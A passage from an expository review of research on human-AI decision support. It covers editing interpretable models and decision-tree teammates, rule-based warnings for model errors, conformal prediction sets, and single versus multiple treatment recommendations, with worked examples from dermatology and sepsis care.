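The 14 people who edited by hand could see how accurate their rules were. The guideline rules were more accurate, but most people preferred rules that reflected their own reasoning. One said, "the more I focused on accuracy, like, the less I used logic." She thought enough bedrooms could make a house expensive even if its living room was small.

Such a preference can be right, as it was in the asthma edit, where the clinicians could explain why the records were misleading and what harm would follow from trusting them. But sales data can be used to test a belief about what house buyers want. If someone cannot name anything the data leave out or distort, a fall in accuracy is good evidence against their edit.

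When people are owed an explanation, it can still be worth giving up some accuracy for a rule that makes sense. Two of the data scientists who tried GAM Changer said they had to remove counterintuitive patterns from lending models because lenders must explain their decisions to applicants.

People in the CoExplain study were much less attached to their thresholds than to their logic. Several asked for help with numbers, such as a normal resting blood pressure. This suggests that it is sensible to let people choose the questions and to take the thresholds from the data.

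### Reprogramming a teammate

A model that acts in a game also follows rules that map each situation to an action. In *Designs for Enabling Collaboration in Human-Machine Teaming via Interactive and Explainable Systems*, Paleja, Chang and colleagues (2024) let people edit such rules in Overcooked-AI, a game in which a person and an AI cook and serve soup together. The AI followed a decision tree with questions about details such as what each player was holding. Each branch ended in a set of probabilities for actions such as fetching an onion. After each round, a player could rearrange the questions and change the actions or their probabilities. These edits carried over to every later round, unlike a change to an agent's plan for one task.

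The researchers put 50 people into five groups of ten. Four groups started with the same tree. One could edit it, one could only look at it, and one never saw it. In the fourth, the AI retrained itself between rounds on the person's recent play. The fifth group played with a black-box neural network trained with many different simulated partners. Everyone played four rounds in each of two kitchens. In one, a barrier forced the players to pass items to each other. In the other, they could work separately, but sharing ingredients earned more per dish.

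The tree started out weaker than the network. With the simulated partners used in training, it averaged 315 points to the network's 403 in the first kitchen, and 171 to 295 in the second. The experiment therefore compared a weaker teammate that people could change with a stronger one that they could not.

In the kitchen with the barrier, the black-box group had higher top scores than any of the tree groups, and no group improved reliably over the four rounds. The editors' average fell after the first round and later recovered. However, several editors beat the black-box group's highest score in the third or fourth round.

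Editing worked better in the second kitchen. The editors improved significantly between the first and fourth rounds, as did the group whose AI retrained itself. By the last round, the editors scored higher than people who could only look at the tree. The black-box group still scored higher than the editors, but the difference was not statistically significant. With only ten people per group, that is weak evidence that the two were equal. People who could see the tree but not change it did measurably no better than people who couldn't see it.

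No group came close to the 408 points scored by two simple programs that the researchers had written to share ingredients. Players who already knew about decision trees improved more in the second kitchen, and ratings of the editing screen varied widely.

More recent work tries to build teammates that are both strong and editable. *Distilling LLM Reasoning into an Interpretable Policy Tree for Human-AI Collaboration* uses a language model's reasoning to build readable trees, which might give people a better starting point. *Controllable Complementarity* (2025) instead trains a teammate by reinforcement learning (trial and error) and gives people explicit controls over its behaviour.

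### Warning people when the rules and the model disagree

With the tools so far, people have to notice faults themselves. In *RuleEdit*, Lee and Teo tested a warning system on the assessment of stroke patients. A neural network grades videos of patients raising a hand to the mouth. It gives one grade for how completely the hand reaches its target and another for compensation, such as leaning the trunk or lifting the shoulder to get it there.

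The system also applies three simple rules. Each uses two thresholds to sort one measurement of the movement into one of three grades. When the rules contradict the network, the screen highlights the mismatch.

These mismatches identified the network's errors better than its own uncertainty did. On a scale where 1 means catching every error with no false alarms, they scored 0.64, while several measures of the network's uncertainty scored 0.46–0.49. Disagreement among three separately trained copies of the network scored 0.52. Copies of one network probably make many of the same errors, while the rules are a different way of analyzing the movement.

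The rules also performed well at grading on their own. Lee and Teo report a performance score of 0.91 for the rules, compared with 0.83 for the network on reach and 0.81 on compensation. If those scores are comparable, part of the benefit came from showing people a second, better model, and warnings based on weaker rules would help less.

The 21 participants were nine rehabilitation therapists and 12 novices, mostly nurses and students. They first graded 14 videos alone. They then made 14 decisions with ordinary AI support, which included the AI's confidence and an explanation, and 14 with the same support plus mismatch warnings. Half did the two sets in the opposite order. The researchers chose the cases so that the AI was wrong on four of every 14.

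| | Without warnings | With warnings |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the person alone | 67.7% | 67.9% |
| Accuracy of the AI alone | 70.8% | 73.0% |
| Team accuracy | 69.7% | 82.0% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | 58.4% | 37.9% |
| Rejected the AI when it was right | 11.9% | 4.8% |
| Changed a right answer to a wrong one | 12.7% | 4.7% |

Without warnings, people working with the AI did slightly worse than the AI alone. With warnings, the team achieved complementary performance, meaning it did better than either the person or the AI alone. Over-reliance and under-reliance both fell, although people still followed the AI on more than a third of its errors.

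The clearest change among the therapists was in under-reliance, the share of the AI's correct answers they rejected, which fell from 13.6% without warnings to 1.1% with them. Their over-reliance also fell, from 57.7% to 43.9%, but that change was not statistically significant. They may have treated the absence of a warning as a sign that the AI was right. That habit would be reasonable when the rules are good, but the therapists could miss any error that the rules and the network share.

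### Edits that help one patient and harm others

In the second half of the study, the same people tried to improve the model. They could relabel a video or change the thresholds in a rule. A rule change applied only to the patient they made it for. Before committing a change, they saw an estimate of its effect on the model's performance. In one condition, they also saw where the patients and the centre of each grade would move on a map that places similar cases close together.

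People's edits improved the model by 11.5 points for the patient concerned when they saw only the performance estimate, and by 36.4 points when they also saw the map. Everyone saw at least the estimate, so the study shows what the map added but not how much previews help overall. Lee and Teo calculated these gains after the sessions, and no clinician made decisions with the edited models.

Applying the edits across patients gave a very different result. Edits made with the estimate alone improved performance by 2.4 points, while those made with the map lowered it by 5.1. The map may have helped people tailor their edits so closely to one patient that the edits worked poorly for others.

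For example, suppose a patient always sits with one shoulder raised, and the model keeps misclassifying his posture as compensation. A therapist raises the threshold for shoulder lift, which corrects the grades on six of the patient's videos. But nine other patients each have one video in which a lift of that size really was compensation. If the new threshold applies to everyone, the model misses those nine cases and makes three more errors overall than it did before the edit.

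Lee and Teo found that compensation was indeed the problem. When they retrained a single model on everyone's corrected labels, its grading of reach improved by two points at best, while its grading of compensation got worse by about 15. They point out that compensation needs a patient-specific assessment, so one standard is unlikely to suit everyone.

### Making an edit safely

Together, these studies suggest a procedure for changing a rule: flagging a likely fault, proposing an edit, previewing it on held-out cases, limiting its scope and keeping a way to undo it. The skin model's "scar" weight illustrates each step.

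That weight counts towards "benign" even where a cancer may have come back. A simple rule could therefore flag any patient for whom the model classifies a new mark as benign when it is close to the scar of an earlier removal. If a dermatologist finds that the model is often wrong about these patients, she has a reason to question the weight. One misread photograph would be a poor reason, because it needs only a local edit.

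She might then propose setting the weight to zero, which she can do directly in an additive model. Other models need a different kind of control. *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026) describes Attune, which lets experts use direct manipulation or chat to steer how a language model scores material. Eight experts from fields including healthcare, education and law tried it. They all used the same version, so the study could not compare them with people who lacked this control.

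Suppose the preview uses 1,000 held-out images, 40 of which show scars. With the new weight, the model catches three more cancers but wrongly flags five more harmless marks, leading to five unnecessary biopsies. Overall accuracy falls by only 0.2 percentage points, but the dermatologist can see the tradeoff in the results for patients with scars. GAM Changer supports this kind of check by recalculating performance for everyone, for the cases in the edited region, or for a group such as women. As the asthma example showed, the dermatologist also has to ask whether the held-out records share the fault she is trying to fix.

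She could limit the edit to patients who have had a skin cancer removed, since scars from other causes do not carry the same risk. If colleagues are also editing the model, someone needs to preview all the changes together, because edits that work separately may conflict. Lee and Teo suggest updating each task separately and checking for conflicts before merging people's feedback.

Finally, she needs to be able to undo the change. GAM Changer saves a dated copy of the model after each edit, with a note that can record the reason. It also requires the user to review every edit before saving the final version. One data scientist said that auditors could use this history. A clinic could also use it to find which version of the model assessed a particular patient and, if an edit turned out to be wrong, to look again at the patients it affected.

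## Choosing a short list of answers to offer

Unlike interventions and edits, a person's choice from a prediction set does not change what the model computes, so this design also works with models whose concepts and rules nobody can read. It suits decisions with a fixed set of possible answers, only one of which is right. Many diagnoses fit this description, but treatment options for sepsis often do not.

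The designer has to decide how long the list should be. Always showing the three most likely diagnoses is simple, but three may be too many when the model is nearly certain and too few when the photograph is blurred. Conformal prediction lets the length vary from case to case while keeping coverage at a level the designer chooses.

### Turning probabilities into a list

The method starts with a calibration set, a group of cases with known answers that the model did not see in training. Suppose it contains nine skin images, which is far too few for real use but easy to follow. Each image gets a score of one minus the probability that the model gave to the true diagnosis. If the model gave it 0.85, the score is 0.15, and a high score means the model did badly. In order, the nine made-up scores are:

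0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.22, 0.30, 0.41, 0.55, 0.70, 0.88

The designer then sets an error allowance, α, the share of cases in which the list may miss the right answer. With n calibration cases, the cutoff is the score in position (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up. With nine cases and an allowance of 20%, the position is 10 × 0.8 = 8, and the eighth score is 0.70.

For a new image, the system scores every possible diagnosis in the same way and lists those at or below the cutoff:

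| Diagnosis | Probability | Score | On the list? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seborrhoeic keratosis | 0.48 | 0.52 | Yes |
| Melanoma | 0.34 | 0.66 | Yes |
| Mole | 0.12 | 0.88 | No |
| Freckle | 0.06 | 0.94 | No |

The doctor therefore sees two options. The cutoff means the list includes any diagnosis with a probability of at least 0.30. If the model had given seborrhoeic keratosis 0.90, that would have been the only option. The list would have been empty if no diagnosis had reached 0.30.

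To see why this works, suppose the new image comes from the same source as the nine calibration images. The score of its true diagnosis is then equally likely to take any of the ten positions when ranked with the other nine scores. It has an 8 in 10 chance of being among the lowest eight, in which case it is at or below the cutoff and the right diagnosis is on the list. This holds even if the model's probabilities are inaccurate. A worse model has higher calibration scores, which raise the cutoff and make the lists longer, but coverage stays the same.

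### What coverage guarantees

The 80% is an average over many patients and many possible calibration sets, so it does not mean that this patient has an 80% chance of having one of the two listed conditions. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025) note in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* that applied papers sometimes make this mistake and describe the method as giving "personalized" uncertainty.

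The lists can also reach the promised average coverage while working badly for one group. Suppose 90% of a clinic's patients have light skin, and the lists include the correct diagnosis for 82% of them but for only 62% of the other patients. Overall coverage is 0.9 × 0.82 + 0.1 × 0.62 = 80%, as promised. Some versions of the method set coverage separately for groups named in advance, but they need more calibration data.

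Even the overall figure can be wrong for a particular calibration set. With only nine cases, there is about a one in eight chance that the true coverage is below 65%. The typical error shrinks with the square root of the number of cases, so a hundred times as many makes it ten times smaller.

The guarantee also no longer applies if new cases differ from the calibration cases, for example if a clinic buys a different camera. In *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024) added heavy blur, snow and frost to photographs after calibrating on clean ones. Coverage still held up well, but the lists became much longer.

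Finally, coverage places no condition on the other answers in the list. *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification* used cell images, some of which experts had given more than one label, and found that the AI's lists matched the experts' sets of labels exactly only about a third of the time. A doctor should not assume that the listed diagnoses are the ones a colleague would consider plausible.

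### How long the list should be

When people must choose from the list, they can be right only if it contains the right answer, so:

team accuracy = coverage × accuracy when the right answer is listed

Some invented values show the tradeoff:

| List | Coverage | Accuracy when the right answer is listed | Team accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 0.98 | 0.74 | 72.5% |
| Medium | 0.90 | 0.85 | 76.5% |
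| Short | 0.70 | 0.95 | 66.5% |

The long list almost always contains the right answer, but it also includes many wrong answers the doctor could choose. The short list makes the choice easy, but a doctor who must choose from it can't be right more than 70% of the time. The medium list works best here, though its coverage is below the 95% that statisticians often use by default.

The best list length also depends on who is choosing. *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (2025) simulated two extreme users. One always recognises the right answer if it is listed, so her accuracy equals coverage and extra options do no harm. The other picks from the list at random, so each extra option hurts accuracy. A dermatologist is presumably closer to the first user than a new trainee is, and could handle a longer list.

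The only sure way to find the best cutoff is to try different ones with real people. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, found a way to speed this up. Their calibration set of 120 cases allows only 120 different cutoffs. They assumed that someone who picks the right answer from a list would also have picked it from any shorter list that still contained it, and that someone who misses the right answer when it is listed would also have missed it on a longer list.

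One person's response to a medium-length list therefore shows what would have happened under at least half of the cutoffs still in question. Repeating this provides some information about all 120 cutoffs after about seven responses, rather than 120 responses. The search continues until some cutoffs are clearly worse than others.

Nobody can check the assumption directly, because a person cannot see the same picture for the first time with two different lists. But the averages fit the assumption, since people were more accurate with shorter lists, except on easy pictures, as long as the right answer was on the list. The researchers also scrambled the responses to make the assumption fail more often. Even in the most extreme case, the search found a cutoff with accuracy only 3.8% below the best.

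### Confining people to the list

In the same study, 2,751 people recruited online gave 194,407 answers about 1,200 photographs from an existing dataset of deliberately noisy images. They had to say which of 16 categories, such as dog, oven or truck, each photograph showed. People working alone were right 76.0% of the time, and the AI alone 84.8%.

Some participants had to pick an answer from the list. Others could also choose "Other" and then name any category. If a list was empty, both groups could choose from all 16 categories. At every cutoff that gave competitive results, participants limited to the list were more accurate than those who could choose "Other".

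Being free to choose an answer outside the list helps a doctor only if she is very good at telling which lists lack the right answer. Suppose coverage is 90%, so that ten of every 100 lists lack the right answer. If she finds it herself in four of those ten cases, she gains four correct decisions. She loses that gain if she rejects the right answer in just four of the 90 cases where the list contains it.

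Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez support this explanation with a count of people who were free to leave the list. Consistently fewer of them succeeded when the list lacked the right answer than failed when the list contained it. But the failures include people who stayed on the list and picked the wrong option, and restricting them to the list would not have prevented those errors. A better test would count only the people who left a list that contained the right answer. The difference in overall accuracy does not depend on this count, so it is better supported than the explanation for it.

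When people must choose from the list, they are certain to be wrong if the right answer is missing, however obvious it is. At 90% coverage, that happens in one case in ten. This hardly matters for a photograph of a truck, but a doctor might recognise a melanoma and be unable to record it. She would also remain responsible for a decision she had not been free to make. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez point out that aircraft already have systems that stop pilots from taking certain actions, so limits on experts are not unusual.

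Their participants were members of the public who knew only what was in the photograph. A doctor who has examined the patient should be better at spotting a wrong list, and so has more to gain from being able to leave it. In medicine, a sensible compromise might be to let doctors leave the list but require a second opinion when they do. The study did not test this, because participants either had to choose from the list or were free to choose any answer.

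### Adaptive lists and lists of three

An adaptive list is longer when the model is less certain. In *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024) tested whether this helps by comparing adaptive lists with fixed lists of three answers. They set the adaptive lists' target coverage to match that of the fixed lists. In each of three tasks, 50 people worked without a list, 50 saw fixed lists and 50 saw adaptive ones. People who saw a list could choose an answer that was not on it.

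| | Object in a photograph | Emotion in an online comment | Type of name in a sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible answers | 20 | 10 | 20 |
| Average length of adaptive lists | 1.68 | 2.49 | 1.82 |
| Coverage of adaptive lists | 94.1% | 91.8% | 98.2% |
| Coverage of fixed lists | 95.0% | 94.4% | 98.3% |
| Accuracy of the AI's top answer | 83.3% | 67.2% | 91.1% |
| More accurate with adaptive lists than the AI alone? | Yes | No | No |

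People were more accurate with adaptive lists than with fixed lists on all three tasks, even though the adaptive lists had slightly lower coverage. On the emotion task, for example, people were right 59.1% of the time with adaptive lists and 55.4% with fixed ones. People were not consistently faster with adaptive lists, perhaps because reading a list also takes time.

A follow-up experiment helps explain the gain. The researchers gave 50 new people longer adaptive lists for the emotion task, averaging 2.77 answers, and accuracy fell to 56.9%. People did about equally well in both versions on lists of the same length, but the longer version had fewer single-answer lists, on which people did best. So a good part of the benefit seems to come from showing one answer when the model's confidence is high and alternatives when it is low.

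On the emotion task, always taking the AI's top answer would have been eight percentage points more accurate than the choices people made with adaptive lists. The participants could not have done this, because the researchers did not show them which listed answer the AI had rated most likely.

On photographs, people working alone were more accurate than the AI, even though they saw each picture for only 0.22 seconds. Adaptive lists made them more accurate still, so people and AI together did better than either alone, which is called complementary performance. But the lists tended to make people less accurate than when working alone on objects that the AI recognised poorly, such as batteries and bandages.

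Cresswell and colleagues also found that people trusted adaptive lists about as often as they should. When the task was labeling emotions, the screen showed a 92% chance that the list contained the answer, and people chose from the list 92% of the time. But people also need to reject the particular lists that lack the answer, and someone who rejects 8% of lists at random will usually reject ones that contain it.

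### Leaving out the model's favourite answer

A conformal list always adds answers in order, starting with the one the model ranks highest. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity with Prediction Sets* (De Toni, Okati and colleagues, 2024) shows that this is not always the best list for the person choosing. The paper's example uses numbered answers, which we replace here with diagnoses. Suppose the model correctly assigns a probability of 0.40 to melanoma, 0.35 to seborrhoeic keratosis and 0.25 to a mole.

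This doctor never confuses keratoses with moles, but she mistakes either of them for melanoma 40% of the time. When the mark is a melanoma, she is equally likely to pick any of the three. With all three on the list, her accuracy is 0.40 × 0.33 + 0.35 × 0.60 + 0.25 × 0.60 = 0.49. If the list contains only keratosis and mole, she gets every keratosis and mole right and every melanoma wrong, so her accuracy is 0.35 + 0.25 = 0.60. A conformal list could not consist of that pair, because it would have to include the model's top answer, melanoma.

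The 60% list would also make her miss every melanoma. A missed cancer and an unnecessary biopsy lower accuracy by the same amount, which is a good reason not to choose a clinic's lists by accuracy alone.

De Toni and colleagues proved that finding the best list is NP-hard, so no known method can do it quickly when there are many possible answers. Their practical alternative builds a list by repeatedly adding whichever answer most improves the person's expected accuracy. If its estimates of that accuracy are right, it never does worse than a standard conformal list. Those estimates require a record of how often the person confuses each answer with each of the others. Their tests used simulated choices, some based on real people's past answers, so we don't yet know how people would react to a list that leaves out the most likely answer.

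### Narrowing the moves in a game

Conformal prediction needs calibration cases with a known right answer. When someone makes a series of decisions, such cases may not exist, because the value of each move depends on later ones. *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* handles this with action sets, which are lists of the moves a person is allowed to make next.

The researchers tested them in a game about fighting a forest fire on a grid of 100 squares. Each turn, the player puts out one burning square, and then the fire may spread from the others to healthy squares nearby. An AI trained on the game rates every burning square, and the system rescales the ratings to run from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). The player may choose any square whose rating is within ε of the best. If four squares have ratings of 1.00, 0.95, 0.91 and 0 and ε is 0.10, the player can choose any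 of the first three. Setting ε to 0 leaves essentially only the square the AI rates highest, while setting it to 1 lets the player choose any burning square.

The system also adds a small random boost to every rating except the best. An answer rated just below the cutoff therefore sometimes makes the list, and the average score changes smoothly with ε. This makes the best value of ε easier to find, because when one value does badly, the search can rule out nearby values and spend more games on promising ones.

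1,600 people played ten games each. With the best value of ε, about 0.1, their average result was 29.65% better than that of people playing unaided and 2.31% better than the AI's own. This is complementary performance, and it is impressive because the AI was so much better than unaided people. Most of the improvement over unaided play came from keeping people close to the AI's choices, but their own judgement also helped.

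However, the margin over the AI is small, and the researchers may have slightly overstated it by picking the best ε using the same games they report. They also acknowledge that they tested one toy game. The system used the same ε at every turn, although a player might benefit from more freedom on some turns than others. A real fire commander would know things the AI did not, such as which road was blocked, and a narrow list could exclude the only workable move.

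### What a person should do with a list

A list does not show which of its options is more likely, so people can use the same list in very different ways. Suppose that before seeing any list, our doctor thinks the mark has a 1/2 chance of being a mole, a 1/3 chance of being a seborrhoeic keratosis and a 1/6 chance of being a melanoma. The system then lists keratosis and melanoma, with 80% coverage. Hullman and colleagues describe several strategies she might follow.

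She might use the list to check her own view. If she gives 80% to the two listed diagnoses, in proportion to her earlier beliefs, she arrives at 53% for keratosis, 27% for melanoma and 20% for a mole. This treats the average coverage as if it applied to her patient, but people may well reason this way. She might instead take the list as final and consider both options equally likely. Or she might guard against the worst case and order a biopsy, because missing a melanoma is worse than removing a harmless growth.

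Hullman and colleagues argue that someone who wants the best result on average has no single correct way to use a list, even if she knows nothing beyond what the model knows. But they cite a proof that someone who wants to limit bad outcomes, and knows only the list and its coverage, does best by guarding against the worst case among the listed answers. *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets* (2026) develops this idea by working out the best decision rule and the best lists together. It also assumes the worst case consistent with the coverage, so it is less useful to someone willing to accept some risk.

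A list is even harder to use when the doctor knows something the model doesn't. Suppose the patient says the mark has grown recently, and such growth is three times as likely with a melanoma as with anything else. If the doctor can see that the model gave melanoma a probability of 0.34, she can triple the odds of 0.34 to 0.66, which raises the probability to 61%. This assumes that the photograph gave the model no information about the growth. With only the list, she has no probability to update. If she must also choose from the list, she can't use her knowledge when it points to a diagnosis that isn't there.

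Probabilities don't remove this problem, as Hullman and colleagues point out. A model's 34% can be correct for patients whose photographs look like this one but wrong for a patient whose mark has grown. A doctor who trusts the number over what she knows may do worse than one who ignores it. But it is at least clear how she should use a probability. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) suggests that conformal methods have had less practical impact than expected from their theory because a prediction is rarely the end goal. A doctor wants to control the harm errors do, but coverage controls only how often the list omits the correct answer.

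### Showing every option's probability

An alternative is to show the probabilities themselves. Zhang and colleagues came close to testing this directly when they asked 600 people to label photographs from about 1,000 categories. Some had no help, while others saw the AI's top answer with its probability, its top ten answers with their probabilities, or an adaptive list with a target coverage of 95%.

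On easy photographs, people did no better with adaptive lists than with the probabilities, and sometimes worse. One likely reason is that some lists were very long. When the researchers made lists for 25,000 clean photographs, more than half had at most one answer, but 1,179 had over 100. On the blurred and frosted photographs, adaptive lists had some advantage, especially when they were short. The AI's top answers were less accurate on these images, so its probabilities were a poorer guide. A short list may therefore be the safer choice when a model's probabilities are unreliable.

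*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested showing people the AI's probability for every option. No group used a short list, so the results are only indirect evidence about lists. In one experiment, 100 people solved puzzles by finding the missing piece of a visual pattern. The researchers chose puzzles on which the AI was right 60% of the time. People working alone were right 24.6% of the time, compared with 60.5% for those who saw the AI's answer and all the probabilities. The latter group did best, but not significantly better than the other groups that had the AI's help, including the one that saw only its answer.

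The result was different for logic questions from the US law school admission test. The AI was again right 60% of the time. People who saw every probability were right on 47.0% of the questions, about the same as the 48.5% for those who saw only the AI's answer. People who saw written explanations from a language model were right on 72.5%. People can follow a written argument and may notice errors in it, but a probability of 70% for one answer gives them nothing to check. A bare list of answers also gives them nothing to check, which is one reason to consider showing evidence without a recommendation.

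The researchers also calculated how well a simple rule would have done on the visual puzzles. The rule took the AI's answer whenever the AI's top probability was far enough ahead of its second, and otherwise kept the answer of the person who had seen the probabilities. It would have been right 69.5% of the time, nine points more than the same people achieved when they made every decision themselves, so people did not make full use of the information in the probabilities. The rule works much like a binding list that contains one answer when the AI is confident and every answer when it is not. The size of the gain is uncertain because the calculation used the answers of only 20 people and nobody has worked under the rule.

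## Offering alternative treatments, plans and analyses

A doctor can accept most of a suggested treatment plan but change the dose, drop a drug or wait an hour before starting, whereas she has to take a diagnosis from a prediction set as it stands. People can adapt travel plans and data analyses in the same way. Nobody can list every possible version in advance, so designers cannot offer the guaranteed coverage that some lists of diagnoses have. Designers still have to choose how many options to show, how much they should differ, whether to rank them, and whether to show them before or after the person's own attempt.

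### How many options, and how different

Suppose each treatment an AI suggests has a 40% chance of suiting the patient. If the suggestions are independent, the chance that at least one is suitable is 64% with two, 78% with three and 87% with four. Each extra option adds less than the one before but takes about as long to check. If the options are nearly identical, the chance stays close to 40% however many there are. *Right-Sizing Communication and Recommendation Set Size in AI-Assisted Search* (2026) models this trade-off between a better fit and the attention needed to review a larger set.

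This makes varied options look best, but they are also harder to choose between. *Decision-aware User Simulation Agent for Evaluating Conversational Recommender Systems* (2026) summarises consumer research showing that people feel conflicted and often put off a decision when each option is better in some respect and none is clearly best. A doctor with a deteriorating patient usually can't delay the way a shopper can.

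The number of options can also influence people when the options are almost interchangeable. Altinger, Maher and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple Suggested Care Alternatives and Decision-Making of Primary Care Physicians*, gave 402 US physicians two written cases. In one, a patient with back pain asks for more oxycodone, an opioid, and an alert suggests anti-inflammatory drugs instead. When the alert named one such drug, 30.5% of physicians switched to it. When it named two, three or four, 55.2%, 58.8% and 55.2% switched, respectively. Across both cases, physicians favoured an alternative in 44% of decisions when they were offered one and 62% when they were offered more.

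An influential earlier experiment by Redelmeier and Shafir found the reverse, with the share choosing an alternative falling from 47% to 28% when a second drug was offered. Random picking does not explain the new result well, since it would have produced 50%, 67%, 75% and 80% as the list grew. Altinger and colleagues suggest that physicians may have grouped the similar drugs and taken their number as an implicit recommendation. If so, a system that shows three versions of one plan and one version of another steers the doctor toward the first, even without explicitly recommending it.

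The trial did not involve AI, and the researchers wrote the cases so that every choice was reasonable. It therefore shows that having more options can change decisions, but not that it improves them.

### Ranking the options

*Agentic Path Maps* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 56 papers on systems that display several options. Some of these systems mark a preferred option with text or colour, or put it at the top. Ranking makes a list quicker to use but gives people a default, so a ranked list may work much like a single recommendation. A recommendation may also change how much evidence people require before they decide. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) measured that threshold separately from people's ability to judge the evidence.

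None of the experiments below compared a ranked list with an unranked one, but some participants commented on the issue. A physician who saw several sepsis treatments complained of "opposing recommendations with similar confidence". A participant in the *Agentic Path Maps* experiment wanted to know which analysis the AI recommended, but also wanted to keep the others in view in case of disagreement.

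### Asking for the person's own attempt first

People may never think of their own options if they see the AI's first, but they may be reluctant to change an answer they have already committed to. *Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models* (McDuff, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2025) tested AMIE, a language model that Google researchers trained for medical reasoning, by having people commit to an answer before they saw the model's options.

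Twenty general physicians worked on 302 difficult cases published in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Two physicians read each case, and each wrote a list of three to ten possible diagnoses without help. One then revised their list using internet searches and reference works, while the other could also question AMIE. Specialists who knew the final diagnosis checked whether it was on each list.

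| | Right diagnosis among the top ten | Right diagnosis ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians without help | 33.6% | 15.9% |
| Physicians with search | 44.5% | 24.3% |
| Physicians with AMIE | 51.8% | 25.2% |
| AMIE alone | 59.1% | 29.2% |

AMIE's suggestions added the right diagnosis to 73 lists that had lacked it, compared with 37 for search. But physicians with AMIE ranked the right diagnosis first only slightly more often than those with search, so AMIE's advantage was in widening the range of diagnoses they considered. Part of the gain may come from longer lists, since the median length rose from six diagnoses to eight with AMIE and to seven with search.

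The physicians working with AMIE did worse than AMIE alone, so the teams did not achieve complementary performance. AMIE was still right 59.4% of the time when the researchers cut its lists to the length of the physicians' own, so its longer lists do not fully explain its advantage.

McDuff and colleagues give several possible reasons for the gap. Physicians tended to stick to their original lists (anchoring), and writing a list first may have made this worse. Some of their follow-up questions led AMIE towards conclusions that the evidence did not support. AMIE did not show how uncertain its suggestions were, so physicians had little help deciding which to keep. In 11 cases, the right diagnosis was on the physician's first list but missing from the revised one.

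Nobody in the experiment saw AMIE's list before making their own, so the experiment cannot show how much of the gap came from that order. The cases were also puzzles with enough clues to reach an answer, whereas a doctor seeing a new patient rarely has such complete information.

### One treatment or several for sepsis

Sepsis is a dangerous reaction to infection that can lower blood pressure until the organs no longer get enough blood. Doctors can raise the pressure with intravenous fluids or with vasopressors, drugs that tighten the blood vessels. Excess fluid can collect in the lungs, and experts often disagree about the right balance.

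*Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) studies an AI that chooses among 12 treatments. Each combines one of four fluid plans (none, up to a litre, more than a litre, or diuretics to remove fluid) with one of three vasopressor plans (none, one, or several). For each patient, the AI finds the 100 most similar cases in hospital records, groups them by the treatment they received, and recommends the treatment with the lowest death rate.

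The researchers estimated from the records of 6,928 patients that following the AI would have led to better outcomes than the original doctors' decisions. The advantage disappeared in some kinds of complex case where doctors most want help, such as patients with abnormal results in several organ systems.

The researchers then gave 228 US critical care physicians written versions of complex cases. Each physician treated four to six patients from a set of six, choosing from 14–16 treatments that included conditional plans such as "give fluid, then start a vasopressor if there is no response". The researchers randomly assigned each physician to see one of three kinds of advice:

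- the treatment with the lowest estimated risk of death
- two or three low-risk treatments to consider
- one to three high-risk treatments to avoid

Everyone also treated one randomly chosen patient without the AI. Five sepsis experts had already rated every treatment for every patient from 1 (most likely harmful) to 7 (most likely helpful). A decision counted as optimal if the chosen treatment had the highest rating for that patient.

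| Advice | Optimal decisions | Expected if physicians had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| Options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |
| No AI | 47.1% | not applicable |

The only statistically significant difference between these groups was that physicians who saw one recommended treatment did better than those who saw options to avoid (p = 0.002). The recommendation's lead over no AI (p = 0.077) and over options to consider (p = 0.14) could be due to chance. The analysis the researchers had planned in advance, which used the full seven-point ratings, also found only that difference. A supplementary analysis favoured the single recommendation over all three alternatives, but it adjusted for the quality of the advice and counted any treatment that was good enough.

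The experiment gives good reason to doubt the researchers' expectation that a list of options is safer when the advice is poor. It does not establish that one recommendation is better than several options, or better than no AI.

The last column of the table partly explains why the list did not help. The list always included the recommended treatment plus one or two others, but the expected share of optimal decisions was almost the same as for the single recommendation. On average, the extra options were therefore no better than the recommended treatment.

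### Moving from poor advice to a better treatment nearby

Physicians who saw a single recommendation did far better than they would have by always following it. To find out how, the researchers arranged the treatments in a grid, with fluid plans along one side and vasopressor plans along the other. Two treatments are neighbours if they differ by one step in either fluids or vasopressors.

Suppose the AI recommends up to a litre of fluid and no vasopressor. A physician may agree about the fluid but think the blood pressure is too low to manage without one. She can keep the fluid plan and add a vasopressor, which Sivaraman and colleagues call advice adaptation. In their experiment, physicians tended to accept the AI's fluid plan and adjust the vasopressors.

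One patient was a 64-year-old woman with pneumonia whose blood pressure had fallen to 80/45 although she was already on a vasopressor. Adding a vasopressor while avoiding fluids was similar to the AI's recommendation but not identical. Physicians who saw the recommendation chose this similar treatment 18 percentage points more often than physicians without the AI.

Across all the cases, physicians adapted the advice more when it was poor:

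| Choice | Without AI | With one recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| The recommended treatment, all cases | 8.0% | 26.8% |
| A neighbour, when the advice was good | 48.7% | 21.3% |
| A neighbour, when the advice was poor | 25.5% | 38.8% |

The rise in the last row was not significant by itself (p = 0.09), but the difference between good and poor advice was (p < 0.001). However, physicians' shift towards accepting the recommendation outright did not differ significantly between good and poor advice, so some over-reliance remained.

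Adaptation worked because the AI's poor recommendations were close to good ones. When the advice was poor, the odds that a decision was optimal were about 48 times higher for a treatment next to the recommended one than for one further away. If the AI had recommended something far from the best treatment, moving towards that recommendation would have done harm. The researchers also added this analysis after collecting the data, and it covers only six patients, so advice adaptation needs testing on new cases.

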